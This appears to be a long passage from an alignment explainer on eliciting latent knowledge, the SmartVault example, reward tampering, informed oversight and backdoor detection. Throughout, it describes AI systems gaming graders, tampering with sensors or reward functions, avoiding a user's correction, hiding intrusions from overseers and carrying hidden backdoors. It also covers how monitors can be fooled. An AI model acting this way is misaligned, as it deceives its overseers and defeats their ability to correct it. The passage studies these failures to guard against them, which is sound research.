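Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty inside the predictor. To make a hard forecast, the predictor might use an inner model of the world to decide what to calculate next, much as a person decides what to work out on scratch paper. The inner model would have latent knowledge of its own, and the calculations might produce more. A reporter that can translate the rest of the predictor may be unable to translate this knowledge, in which case developers would have to solve smaller versions of ELK within the original problem.

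The human simulator can return at this level too. If the predictor trains an inner model while making a forecast, the reporter could train an inner reporter to go with it. But a reporter that has learned only to minimise its own loss might train the inner reporter to answer as a human would. The search inside the predictor is also a worry, because a powerful model that reasons about how to achieve a low loss can probably tell whether a situation could have appeared in training. It may behave quite differently in situations that could not.

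Christiano and colleagues sketched some possible approaches, such as having training identify the inner model so that people can apply ELK to it directly, or asking the AI to give evidence that each of its answers is good. But they had very little idea how hard this problem would be. It might become straightforward once ELK works for simpler predictors, or it might contain most of the difficulty.

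### Is the division useful?

The distinction between inner and outer alignment helps show developers what to fix. They can ask how the objective they supplied would score the bad behaviour. The vault's grader gives the picture a very high score, so they need a better grader or a different way of using it. The maze agent's reward function gives no reward for the red filter, so the developers should look at what the network learned, since a better reward function isn't the obvious remedy. More varied training might help, such as training with doors of several colours.

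Turner objects to the strategy suggested by dividing alignment into outer and inner, which is to find an objective that captures what people want and then make an AI care about that objective alone. Nobody has managed the first step for any real task that they didn't already know how to specify in detail. Researchers have failed even with simple goals, such as producing diamonds or copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. Turner blames the strategy because simple goals seem to cause as much trouble as complicated ones.

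Turner also denies that the training objective has to express the final goal. Training changes a network a little at a time, as a chisel shapes a statue, and a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat just for lifting its front paws. On this view, developers should ask what each reward will teach the network. Turner would rather train an AI to value diamonds than to value a grader's estimate of them.

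Turner's remaining argument is that people have reward circuitry in their brains but don't live to activate it. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not maximising his brain's reward. In a case from the 1980s, a woman who could stimulate her brain through an electrode implanted for pain relief did so for whole days, neglecting her family and developing an open sore on the finger she used for the controls. Turner concludes that human values are inner alignment failures, and that insisting on inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced those values. Turner estimates that this is only about one bit of evidence, enough to move someone from even odds to two to one.

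A reviewer of the essay accepted the comparison of reward to a chisel but thought it made alignment look harder, because if rewards determine an AI's values only indirectly, developers have less control over those values than they hoped. Turner concedes that people can control a reward function much better than they can control what a network learns to value. He also accepts the usual approach for chess, where a program can check exactly who has won.

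Some people who use the inner/outer division hold a weaker version than the one Turner attacks. In an interview that Turner quotes, Christiano doubts that anyone can look at a system and sort its parts into inner and outer. He mostly uses the terms for a particular two-step plan. Hubinger has written that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was presuming that the right way to build an aligned model is to find an aligned objective and then a model that optimises for it.

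In Hubinger's milder version, the reward function describes the goal that developers want the AI to have, such as collecting gold coins, but it doesn't have to be safe against every trick. Suppose a person watches an AI through one-way glass and presses a reward button when it seems to touch a gold coin. The AI could fool the person by covering the glass with a convincing video display, but if training has produced an AI that cares about gold coins, it has no reason to. Turner finds this version much more acceptable. In a dialogue written by Turner and broadly approved by Hubinger, Hubinger's side adds that developers would probably still need more training examples to rule out an interest in silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

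Daniel Ziegler, whose approach Turner also describes, asks for more. He wants developers to be able to grade every training situation that the AI can understand, and he wants the AI to make at least an acceptable decision in every situation it could face once deployed. Turner thinks both demands are excessive, since probably no human has ever met the second.

The comparison with a chisel is a reason to consider building something other than a SmartVault, but it doesn't solve the SmartVault's problem. The SmartVault uses its grader to score plans every time it makes a decision, not only in training, so the grader's errors matter for as long as the vault operates.

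### Changing the grader and fooling it

Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces an agent's reward. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, distinguish it from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward function without changing it. Their example of tampering is a small grid world that contains rocks, diamonds and words stating which of these earns a reward. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks, and the agent can push the words around. It gets the most reward by rearranging the words so that rocks earn the reward, and then collecting rocks.

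Their remedy is current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for "reward function". The agent imagines possible futures and judges all of them with the reward function it has now:

```
standard agent:    maximise  sum over t of R( S_t ; θ_t )
current-RF agent:  maximise  sum over t of R( S_t ; θ_k )
```

S_t is the state of the world at time t, θ_t is the setting of the reward function at time t, and k is the time at which the agent is choosing. Suppose the current reward function gives 1 for a delivered diamond and −1 for a delivered rock, and the agent can deliver one diamond and two rocks. A standard agent first changes the reward function so that rocks also earn 1, then delivers all three objects and collects 3. A current-RF agent scores the same future by the current reward function and gets 1 − 2 = −1, so it prefers to deliver only the diamond, which scores 1. When Everitt and colleagues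 tested both agents in the grid world, the standard agent soon learned to tamper and earned more reward, while the current-RF agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

A current-RF agent may still resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the task in which the reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. A current-RF agent that foresees how the correction will change its later actions avoids the user and gathers rocks. Another variant, which plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions, has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

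Christiano and colleagues note that the SmartVault already uses current-RF optimisation. It scores every forecast with its present grader, so a plan doesn't score higher for installing a more generous grader later. The SmartVault still chooses the picture, because the present grader scores that forecast too highly. Current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to change the grader but not the incentive to find plans that the grader overrates. Everitt and colleagues say that their methods leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

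Turner argues that no physical grader can be a safe objective. However high a device's reading is when things go well, an agent with enough control over the world could raise it by altering the device. A penalty for tampering wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would incur it briefly and then receive the inflated score for much longer. This argument is a good one for agents that seek high future readings from the device. It doesn't apply to a planner that judges imagined futures with its present grader, but that planner can still exploit the grader's mistakes.

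The picture does count as tampering in a broader sense. Everitt and colleagues also discuss agents that tamper with the reward function's input, changing how that input relates to the facts that matter for the task. They class this as a special kind of gaming. Other exploits involve no tampering. For example, a planner might make objects that a diamond-counting formula scores too highly, while every sensor works properly.

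One proposed remedy for input tampering is to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, an idea Everitt and colleagues credit to Hibbard. In their example, an agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Because it can also clear the lens later, it has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are so that it can predict what it will see then. A reward function based on this internal record could ignore the pictures. This is similar to the plan to ask the SmartVault's predictor about the diamond.

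The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for one model would encourage the opposite behaviour if used with the other. Keeping the same predictive model avoids this error, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent may still be able to game the reward function by getting into belief states that the function misinterprets.

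## How could plan search exploit a direct translator?

A direct translator would stop the SmartVault from putting a picture in front of the camera. It would report that the diamond was gone, so a planner that ranked plans by its answers would put that plan near the bottom.

Turner doesn't think this makes the design safe. *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) lists schemes he wants researchers to abandon, including an AI that looks for plans after which a superintelligent direct reporter would say the diamond is in the room. A footnote refers to his analysis, earlier that year, of how brute-force plan search might exploit such a scheme. He accepts that perfectly safe graders exist in principle, but he doesn't expect anyone to find one. He judges, without experimental evidence, that the chance of failure is about 90% even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner.

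### From the plan to the answer

Turner argues that if an AI searches over all plans, its criterion must give low scores to even the worst adversarial inputs. With a direct translator, the planner proposes an action sequence, the predictor predicts what will happen, and the reporter turns the predictor's internal state into a probability that the diamond will still be on the pedestal. That probability is the plan's score.

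The search never compares plans by where the diamond will actually be. It compares the reporter's outputs, so a plan can win because of a mistake at any step. The error in the score, which was X in the formula U = V + X, now has three parts:

```
score − value  =  (R − B)  +  (B − D)  +  (D − V)
```

R is the reporter's answer, which serves as the score. B is the probability that the predictor gives to the diamond being safe, and D is the true probability. V is the plan's value to the owner, on the same scale from 0 to 1. R − B is therefore a translation error, B − D is a prediction error, and D − V is whatever the question about the diamond leaves out. Some invented plans show how each part can produce a high score:

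| Plan | R | B | D | V | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traps that usually work | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | None |
| A door that the predictor wrongly expects to hold | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | Prediction |
| A theft that the reporter misreads | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Translation |
| A vault that seals the owner inside | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | Question |

The search would rank all the bad plans above the traps. By definition, a direct translator has R = B wherever the predictor has a definite view, so a translation error can only come from a reporter that developers mistook for a direct translator. Prediction errors and narrow questions would remain even with a real one.

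### When the predictor is wrong

Suppose the planner can choose among a million plans. For 100 of them, the predictor gives a probability of 0.999 that the diamond will be safe, but a thief will take it. Among the plans that would keep the diamond safe, the highest probability is 0.97. The direct translator honestly reports the predictor's probabilities, so the search picks one of the 100 and the owner loses the diamond.

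These mistakes would be hard to notice beforehand. They raise the predictor's average estimate across the million plans by only 0.0001, and a developer who checked 1,000 plans at random would have a 90% chance of missing all of them. They could come from anything missing from the training data, or from information about the plan that the planner has and the predictor lacks. For example, a predictor trained without any examples of thieves using acid might overestimate how secure a steel door is.

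The predictor's accuracy on the plans it rates most highly matters more here than its overall accuracy. Suppose it gave 0.999 to 100,000 plans and was wrong about 100 of them. It would make the same number of mistakes, but 0.999 would now be a fair estimate, and a planner that broke ties at random would choose a bad plan only once in 1,000 times. Probabilities that match the actual frequencies are calibrated. If the predictor's probabilities stayed calibrated however the planner selected among plans, there would be no optimizer's curse, for the same reason that Smith and Winkler's corrected scores avoid it. But a predictor can be calibrated on the plans in its training data and still be badly overconfident about the few that a search over all plans ranks first.

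The risk also depends on how people use the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe evaluators who reject a plan when the answer is "no", which selects less strongly than searching for the highest possible answer. Suppose 9,900 sound plans score at least 0.95. A planner that picks at random from all the plans above that threshold would choose one of the 100 bad plans 1% of the time, whereas a planner that picks the highest score would choose one every time. But most of this advantage could disappear if the planner then ranked the remaining plans by their predicted footage, because the same mistaken predictor produces the footage.

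With a direct translator, the search finds plans that don't work as predicted, so a more accurate predictor leaves fewer of them to find. With a human simulator, the search finds plans that are correctly predicted to fool people, and a more accurate predictor makes those plans more reliable. A direct translator would therefore be a real improvement, although the owner would still depend on the predictor's most optimistic forecasts being correct.

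If a thief dissolves the steel door, the camera will show an empty pedestal. The owner will see that the forecast was wrong, and the developers can train the predictor on the case. But the developers would never discover some other errors. *Is ELK enough?*, which describes joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers plans that tamper with every sensor in ways the sensors can't detect. The tampering, which it calls "going into the matrix", feeds the sensors the data they would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. The rest of the plan can do anything that doesn't undo the tampering.

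*Is ELK enough?* points out that for some predictors, a direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond physically was, even if somebody had stolen it. Such a predictor might forecast the footage by working out what the cameras would have shown if the vault had done nothing. It could model an undisturbed room with a diamond on the pedestal and never calculate where the real diamond went, since tracking the real one would take extra computation without improving the forecast. The direct translator would find the diamond in the modelled room and report it. The recorded footage would match the forecast, so training on that footage would not correct the mistake.

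Evaluators might catch this plan by asking instead whether the video shows what is really happening in the room. If the predictor represented the tampering, the direct translator would answer "no" to that question while still answering "yes" about the diamond. But if the predictor had only learned to forecast an undisturbed room after certain actions, it isn't clear whether that would count as knowing about the tampering, or what an honest reporter should say.

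### When the reporter misreads the predictor

Developers who try to train a direct translator may get a reporter that only resembles one. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the problem as especially hard under a severe "ontology mismatch", meaning the predictor divides the world into very different things and categories from the ones people use.

A reporter could also learn wrong mappings other than the human simulator. In the Game of Life example, object D is a glider, which has five live cells and always fits in a three-by-three square. Five live cells can be placed in such a square in 126 ways, and 16 of these are gliders, counting each stage of movement and each direction of travel. Suppose that every five-cell cluster in the training examples happened to be a glider. A reporter could then learn to answer "yes, there is a D" whenever it finds five live cells in a three-by-three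 square. It would read the predictor's cells directly and answer every training question correctly, but it would be wrong about the other 110 patterns. If all 126 patterns were equally easy to make, a planner searching for a "yes" would make something other than a glider 87% of the time.

This reporter has learned an interpretation of "D" that makes all the teacher's answers true, which is all the training required. The same could happen with the word "diamond". If the training examples contained no good replicas, a reporter might take the word to mean any object that reflects light as a diamond does. It would correctly report an empty pedestal behind a picture, but it would call a glass copy a diamond.

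Such interpretations are possible, but training might not produce them. People who learn a word from a few examples usually agree about new cases, perhaps because they find the same interpretations natural. A network might learn those interpretations too, particularly if its concepts resembled human ones. The argument is more worrying when the ontology mismatch is severe, because there is then less reason to expect the interpretation people have in mind to be the easiest one for the network to learn.

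A reporter could also make good use of the predictor's knowledge without translating it faithfully. It might predict what a set of imaginary extra cameras would show, then answer as a person would after watching all the footage. These cameras could reveal the room behind the picture. But a plan could still hide the theft from the extra cameras, even though the predictor represented it, and the search would then favour that plan.

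Ordinary tests could easily miss these mistakes. A reporter that misreads one internal state in a million has a 99% chance of answering all of 10,000 randomly chosen test questions correctly. Checking that its answers depend on more than the footage wouldn't rule out such mistakes either. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a direct translator can distinguish situations that look the same. But a reporter could also earn this reward by answering at random.

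Still, the planner can't exploit every misreading. Each plan it considers produces one internal state in the predictor, so a misread state is harmless if no available plan leads to it. The mistake also has to favour the plan, because the planner may choose a disaster if the reporter wrongly answers "yes" but only loses a good option if it wrongly answers "no".

A reporter that met Christiano and colleagues' standard would answer correctly in every clear case, but the standard doesn't specify how it should answer in unclear cases, such as when a diamond's atoms are slowly replaced. If the reporter answered "yes" with high confidence in these cases, the planner would choose a plan that led to one whenever that plan outscored the best plan for keeping the original stone.

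### When the question is too narrow

A plan can be terrible even if a direct translator answers every question correctly. The vault might keep the diamond safe by sealing the owner inside or by releasing a gas that kills anyone who comes near. In either case, the translator would truthfully report that the diamond was still on the pedestal.

The evaluators could also ask whether the owner is free to leave and whether anyone is hurt. Each extra question removes some bad plans, but the search can still choose among the rest. Suppose there are ten kinds of serious harm, each occurring independently in 10% of the plans that keep the diamond safe. If the evaluators ask about seven of them, 27% of the plans that pass will still involve at least one of the other three. The proportion could be higher among the highest-scoring plans, because injuring or confining people is an effective way to keep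 them away from a diamond.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) for a very general and powerful AI, without relying on a complete list of harms. Their approach uses indirect normativity, in which developers specify a process for working out what is good instead of stating the answer. Answers to narrow questions might establish that people are alive, safe and free to think things through. Those people could then decide what they want, so the AI wouldn't need its own theory of a good future.

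This only works if the people remain fit to judge, and some ways of influencing them may escape narrow questions altogether.

Suppose a plan leaves tiny machines in people's neurons. Christiano and colleagues accept that a narrow reporter might not flag them. People might walk, talk and remember as before, so true answers to the usual questions about their health would be reassuring. Whether the machines had damaged anyone's judgement might depend on facts about the brain that people have no concepts for.

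In such cases, Christiano and colleagues would score an outcome by the average value of the possible worlds that look equally good. Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit the same answers. In 999 of them nothing is wrong, and each is worth 0.9. In the other, machines have ruined everyone's judgement, and it is worth 0. If the evaluator gives every world the average value of about 0.899, the planner gains nothing by choosing the bad one, though undetectable harm might still happen by accident.

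But a search doesn't pick at random from the worlds that fit the answers. The machines might help to produce the answers that the evaluators like, for instance by keeping everyone calm and away from the diamond. Many of the plans that earn those answers could then involve machines, even if the machines would otherwise be very rare. If 900 of the 1,000 highest-scoring plans used them, the average value of those plans would be 0.09, and an evaluator who assumed 0.899 would overestimate it by a factor of about ten. To use the right average, the evaluator would need to know what kinds of plans the search tends to find.

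Christiano and colleagues also describe a case that needs no exotic technology, in which an advertisement makes a viewer want paperclips, a standard example of a worthless goal. The reporter could truthfully say that the viewer saw an advertisement, came to no physical harm and changed her mind. But people change one another's minds all the time, and there may be no definite fact about whether the advertisement persuaded or manipulated her.

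If the viewer's later opinion counts towards the score, the planner has a reason to show her the advertisement. Paperclips are easy to make, so a plan that first makes people want them and then fills a warehouse with them could score highly. Christiano and colleagues propose keeping the human who evaluates the outcome separate from the humans in the world being evaluated. An evaluator who hasn't seen the advertisement can learn from the reporter that people now want paperclips, and can disapprove, so the planner no longer gains anything by changing the viewer's opinion. Current-RF optimisation similarly protects against changes to the reward function.

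The evaluator still needs information about the outcome, and the search can favour plans whose descriptions would mislead or manipulate the evaluator. Twenty yes-or-no answers give the search little opportunity to do this, since only about a million sets of answers are possible. A long conversation gives it far more opportunity, but also gives the evaluator a better chance of discovering an unexpected harm.

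This evaluator also may not exist. The AI may need to work out what a person would think if the plan had never influenced them, which is a counterfactual question. Christiano and colleagues say that counterfactuals remain an unsolved part of the problem.

Suppose the advertisement appears on a screen that is blank only during power cuts. If the developers tell the predictor that the screen was blank, it will infer a power cut, and its forecast will describe someone standing in a dark street. The developers want to know what the person would think if the screen were blank and everything else were normal. In a Bayes net, they can set the screen's node to "blank" and remove the arrow leading to it from the power supply. This gives the right answer only if the arrows represent real causes, and a net can make accurate forecasts even if they don't. If the predictor has never needed to represent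 this situation, it may have no latent knowledge of it for a direct translator to report.

Turner rejects indirect normativity whenever it means that an AI optimises the evaluations of an idealised judge, because the AI is still looking for whatever the judge will rate most highly, however wise and well protected the judge is. He makes an exception for an AI that correctly works out which program an altruistic and superintelligent branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off. Such an AI wouldn't be seeking a high rating, though Turner sees almost no chance of building it in time. Christiano and colleagues' replies remove some of the planner's incentives to manipulate people, but Turner's objection applies to the influence the planner still has over the judge, which depends on how much the judge sees and how many plans the planner can try.

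### What would close each gap?

The search could not systematically exploit prediction errors if the predictor stayed calibrated on the plans that the search ranked highest. Even without that calibration, a sound plan could win if it were good enough. If the best sound plan in the earlier example had scored 0.9995 instead of 0.97, it would have beaten all 100 bad plans. The danger is therefore greater on difficult tasks, where even the best sound plan may have only a 60% chance of success and a modest error is enough to put a bad plan ahead of it.

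If the reporter were a direct translator on every internal state that an available plan could reach, the search would have no translation errors to exploit. A reporter that was reliable only on ordinary states would be safe if the search considered only plans that led to those states. Mistakes would be less dangerous if the reporter erred only by answering "no", although the vault might then reject some of its best defences.

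The questions would be sufficient if the owner would accept every plan that received good answers. This may be achievable for a vault that can only dim its lights and sound an alarm. Nobody has such a set of questions for an AI that can act freely in the world for years. Christiano and colleagues' alternative still needs a way to answer counterfactual questions.

A smaller set of actions would help with all of these problems. Turner expects adversarial inputs to cause little trouble when an agent has only a few possible actions, but serious exploits if an action can be as rich as a three-paragraph description in English. A critic who replied to his essay agreed that the danger is important for systems that search a large space of plans for the one with the best predicted consequences. But the critic argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't in itself make an AI safe, because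 something had to generate those plans, presumably not at random.

Closing only one of these gaps would not be enough. In the table of invented plans, a perfect reporter would give the misread theft a score of 0, but the unsafe door and the sealed vault would still score 0.999, higher than the traps. If the developers then corrected the predictor's mistake about the door, the planner would seal the owner inside the vault.

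## Does the overseer need to know how the plan was chosen?

The overseer is whoever judges a plan before the vault carries it out. In the SmartVault, people do this with help from the predictor and the reporter. They see the plan and its predicted results, but not how the planner chose it. A planner that is a learned model may have information about its plan that they never receive.

### Can an AI misuse what it does not know?

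*Is ELK enough?*, the 2022 post by Adam Shimi in which a predictor loses track of the stolen diamond, also describes a plan that builds a "child" AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't predict what the child will do, but it can predict that the cameras will keep showing a safe diamond. Similarly, someone playing chess against Magnus Carlsen can't predict his next move but can predict that he will win. If the predictor stops tracking events once the child exists, a direct translator may have no theft or tampering to report. The evaluators would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors. Shimi doesn't claim that such predictors are likely, but he worries that each new kind of plan may need a question further removed from the diamond, and that evaluators would have to know all these questions in advance.

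Christiano and colleagues judge answers by what the model knows, so a model that doesn't know where the diamond is can meet their standard and still be wrong. A commenter doubted that these cases were dangerous, arguing that an AI can't use a fact it doesn't know to carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can betray its owners. The commenter also asked how the child AI came to be built, and why nobody had applied the same safety techniques to it.

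This is a good argument about deliberate betrayal, because an AI that wants to let a thief in needs some idea of which door the thief can open. But a search can select a harmful plan even if no part of the system understands the harm. Some orchids, for example, have flowers that look and smell like female bees, and male bees pollinate them while trying to mate. The orchid knows nothing about bees, but natural selection favoured flowers that attracted more of them.

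A blind search over plans can work the same way. If the predictor has never learned that acid dissolves steel, the search may pick a plan that relies on a steel door. Neither the planner nor the predictor has information about this weakness, so neither has betrayed the owner.

The AI's ignorance does limit the damage. Suppose the grader mistakenly gives 1,000 plans the top score, and 50 of them lose the diamond while the other 950 only waste electricity. A planner that breaks ties at random loses the diamond 5% of the time. A planner that could tell the plans apart, and whose goal was to lose the diamond, could do so every time. So the commenter's argument is a reason to expect fewer disasters from a blind search, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner will keep the diamond.

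### What a separate planner knows

Shimi replied that he had been thinking of the planner and the predictor as separate systems. In that case, the planner could prepare a treacherous turn that the predictor had not modeled, even if the predictor could have inferred it if necessary.

The design in the ELK report does keep them apart. If the planner is a brute-force search, it has no knowledge to hide. Shimi's reply matters for more practical designs, in which the planner has learned which plans to propose.

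Another comment called a separate planner obviously doomed, at least if the method must work in the worst case. The planner knows how and why it chose its actions, but the predictor receives only the actions, so the planner might choose a bad sequence that the predictor rates as good. The comment compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished text.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* describes Christiano's plagiarism example. Developers want an agent to write an original critical analysis, using a library for research. The agent could copy a passage from an obscure book. It needs to find only one suitable book, but an overseer who has only the analysis may have to compare it with every book in the library.

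Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by applying the rules to the grid. But programmers often find it easier to write their own code than to check someone else's, because they can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to work out whatever the other programmer did.

Multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product. Multiplying 7,919 by 104,729 takes a few minutes by hand and gives 829,348,951. Someone who has only the product and tries the primes in order must test 1,000 of them before finding the smaller factor. If the primes have hundreds of digits, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time. Suppose a plan installs a lock that opens for anyone who enters the factors of a very large number. A planner that made the number by multiplying two primes could give those primes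 to a thief. A predictor given only the number might reasonably forecast that nobody will open the lock.

The comparison with plagiarism is imperfect because an overseer checking for plagiarism cares partly about how the essay was written. If two writers produced the same essay, one by thinking and the other by copying, only the first essay would be original. In the vault, the same actions in the same circumstances have the same results whoever chose them, so the plan's history matters only as evidence about those results. An overseer who could predict every result correctly wouldn't need that evidence, but one who can't would learn a lot from discovering that the planner knew the factors.

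### Which part does the curse fall on?

Shimi's readers then discussed why a planner would choose a plan that looked good but was secretly bad. One reader had imagined a planner that simply chose a plan the reporter approved, and assumed that the reporter would be conservative if it was a direct translator. If so, "Goodhart's curse", the tendency of a search to find the errors in its score, might affect the predictor's understanding of the situation rather than the reporter.

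This is correct but incomplete for a vault that searches by brute force, because a direct translator passes on the predictor's mistakes.

The reply rejected the idea that the planner selects plans based on the reporter's answers. In the training process it described, the planner proposes actions, people use the reporter to understand the probable consequences and how to value them, and their ratings train the planner. If the planner instead made several plans and carried out one that the reporter approved, the objection about plagiarism would still apply, because the planner would know things about those plans that the overseer did not.

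The predictor's mistakes still affect the planner when it is trained on people's ratings. If the predictor wrongly predicts that a bad plan will work, the raters reward the planner for it, which makes similar plans more likely. This can happen without the planner ever representing the predictor's mistake. But if the planner does learn to represent the mistake, it can exploit it in situations that never occurred in training.

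### Informed oversight

"Informed oversight" is Christiano's name for the problem of giving the overseer enough information to judge an agent's actions. The overseer has to know everything the agent knows that bears on whether the action is good, and being more intelligent than the agent in general doesn't guarantee that.

Giving the overseer the same observations as the agent may not be enough either. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and the overseer rewards it whenever the records show no successful attack. Both can read every record, but the agent has learned in training to recognise a faint pattern that marks an intruder, while the overseer sees only routine traffic. An agent that learned to hide intrusions would get the same reward as one that prevented them. The overseer could search the same data for patterns, but might not find everything the agent had learned.

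People who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works, so this problem is less likely to arise unless they got lucky or used very powerful search. Someone who uses a program to search a billion options and accepts the top-scoring one may understand it no better than a plan chosen by another agent. Having a person run the search instead of the AI therefore doesn't make it safe.

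*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* tries to work with less information. Its method lets the overseer specify forbidden actions and changes the rewards so that the agent always prefers some other action to a known forbidden one. The hope is that a large enough penalty can make even a small chance of detection useful. Suppose copying adds 2 points to an essay's score and the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of identifying the source. A 3,000-point penalty would lower a plagiarist's score by 3 points on average, which outweighs the 2 points gained by copying.

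An agent that calculates expected rewards could avoid copying without ever having been caught, but one that learns only from experience might keep copying, since it could copy 500 essays and still have a 61% chance of never being penalized. False accusations also reduce the reward for honest writing, by 0.3 points on average if the overseer wrongly accuses 1 honest essay in 10,000. The overseer needs a realistic chance of finding the problem, too. Guessing the source from a list of 1,000 books succeeds 1 time in 1,000, but guessing the factors of a number with hundreds of digits is so unlikely to succeed that no practical penalty would make up for it.

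"Ascription universality" is Christiano's attempt to state what a fully informed overseer would be like. To ascribe beliefs to a computation is to interpret it as believing something. Since nobody has an agreed definition of what a neural network knows, the overseer should do well under every reasonable interpretation. Roughly, an overseer is ascription universal if, for any computation and any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it, someone who already had the overseer's view would gain nothing by also learning those beliefs. For a planner, one can write the idea like this:

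```
E[ V | overseer's view, planner's view ]  =  E[ V | overseer's view ]
```

V is the plan's true value, and E is the expectation of a well-informed outside observer.

Suppose the overseer thinks the diamond has a 97% chance of staying safe, while the planner's internal calculations give 2%. If the planner has noticed a weak hinge that the overseer missed, the observer would change their estimate on learning about it, so the overseer fails the test. If the overseer knows about the planner's reasoning and knows that it relies on a broken sensor, the observer can keep the overseer's estimate. The overseer can therefore disagree with the planner, but must already have accounted for whatever the planner got right.

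A commenter on Shimi's post guessed at how ARC saw the connection. In theory, the predictor and reporter together would need to search exponentially many computations that the planner might have performed. If the planner had made 100 yes-or-no choices, there would be more than 10^30 combinations. In practice, developers would give the overseer hints about what the planner did. In the factoring example, someone given the hint "7,919" can check it with one division instead of trying 1,000 primes.

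### Putting the three parts on one network

The same discussion included a proposal for providing such hints. The predictor, the planner and the reporter would be three small heads on one large network, with most of the computation in the shared layers. Self-supervised learning, which takes the correct answers from the data itself, would train the predictor's head to forecast observations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would train the planner's head, and some solution to ELK would train the reporter's. The hope is that almost all the relevant knowledge would be in the shared layers, where the reporter could access it. For more assurance, developers could also give the reporter the planner head's outputs, its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while choosing a plan).

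One reader thought the arrangement might be circular, because the shared layers in the ELK report process a finished action sequence, but here the planner needs them to produce one. The reply was that the sequence can vary in length. The network starts with no actions, and the planner's head uses the shared layers to propose the first. The network then processes that action and proposes the second, and so on. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, could encode the actions chosen so far.

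This would help if the planner's reasons were in the shared layers when it chose. In the lock example, the factors might be there when the planner's head proposed installing the lock, even if they didn't appear in the finished plan. By the twentieth action, the factors might no longer affect anything the network computed, so a reporter that examined only the final state could miss them. Developers would need to keep the activations from every step or run the reporter as the plan developed.

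The heads also have to stay small, because a planner's head with many layers of its own could work out a deception after the shared layers had finished. Giving the reporter the head's activations would restore access to that reasoning, but the reporter would still have to interpret the planner's calculations as well as the predictor's. Developers would need a training method that favoured honest answers about both. A human simulator could instead answer "Why did the planner choose this lock?" with the explanation a person would find most convincing.

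Adding search on top of the network would bring back the earlier problem. If the planner's head proposed a million plans and a separate program carried out the one with the best score, the shared layers might contain the reasons for every proposal but not the reason the chosen plan scored highest. That reason could be a mistake that neither head represented. Because of the optimizer's curse, the overseer should at least know how many plans the program compared.

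Training can similarly hide the reasons for a planner's choices. It might give the planner a habit of choosing actions that mislead the raters, because those actions received good ratings. Examining the network as it chooses an action would reveal the habit, but perhaps not why the habit was rewarded. To learn that, an overseer might need records of how each part of the network developed during training.

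Shimi concluded that his post was basically a hardness result for ELK when developers have no access to the planner. He agreed that his examples wouldn't really apply if the reporter could read the planner, but noted that the ELK report never states this as a requirement. Developers would have to get that access in every case, and whether they could would depend on the system's design and how early the safety team gets involved. Without access, they would still face his growing list of questions.

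### Flaws that stay hidden in an open program

Even complete access to a program may not reveal a flaw. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker changes how a program behaves on a randomly chosen secret input, the trigger, while keeping its behavior the same on almost every other input. The defender receives the altered program and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

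They prove that the defender can succeed efficiently if the original program belongs to a class that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. The defender trains a fresh copy on the altered program's ordinary behaviour and checks whether the two disagree about the input. For programs in general, however, they show that an attacker can hide the change from every efficient defender if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. They also show that defence is sometimes possible even where learning is hard, as with decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests.

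The negative result concerns an attacker who hides the flaw deliberately, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would hide a planner's reasons equally well. The defender in the game also never sees the attacker hiding the flaw. The shared network would give its overseer more information, because the reporter could examine the planner's calculations while the planner was choosing. If a flaw arose in training, the record of how it developed would be a long series of small changes to the network's weights, and the overseer would still have to work out what those changes meant.

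## Would an agent that valued the goal directly avoid the problem?

In the designs considered so far, the planner carries out the plan with the best score, and somebody else has to make sure the score is right. Turner thinks this arrangement causes the problem. An agent that wanted diamonds, rather than a high score for diamond-making, would have no reason to look for mistakes in the score. It would want to avoid mistakes in its own judgement, because it would get fewer diamonds if it acted on them.

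A defender of Turner's view defined "wanting" fairly mechanically, saying that an agent wants whatever its choices ultimately depend on. Suppose an agent expects plan A to make ten diamonds and earn a grade of 6, and plan B to make none and earn a grade of 9. A grader-optimizer chooses B for its higher grade, while an agent that values diamonds chooses A for its diamonds.

### Two children

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could choose what he cares about. Turner calls him evaluation-child if he cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and value-child if he cares about working hard and behaving well itself.

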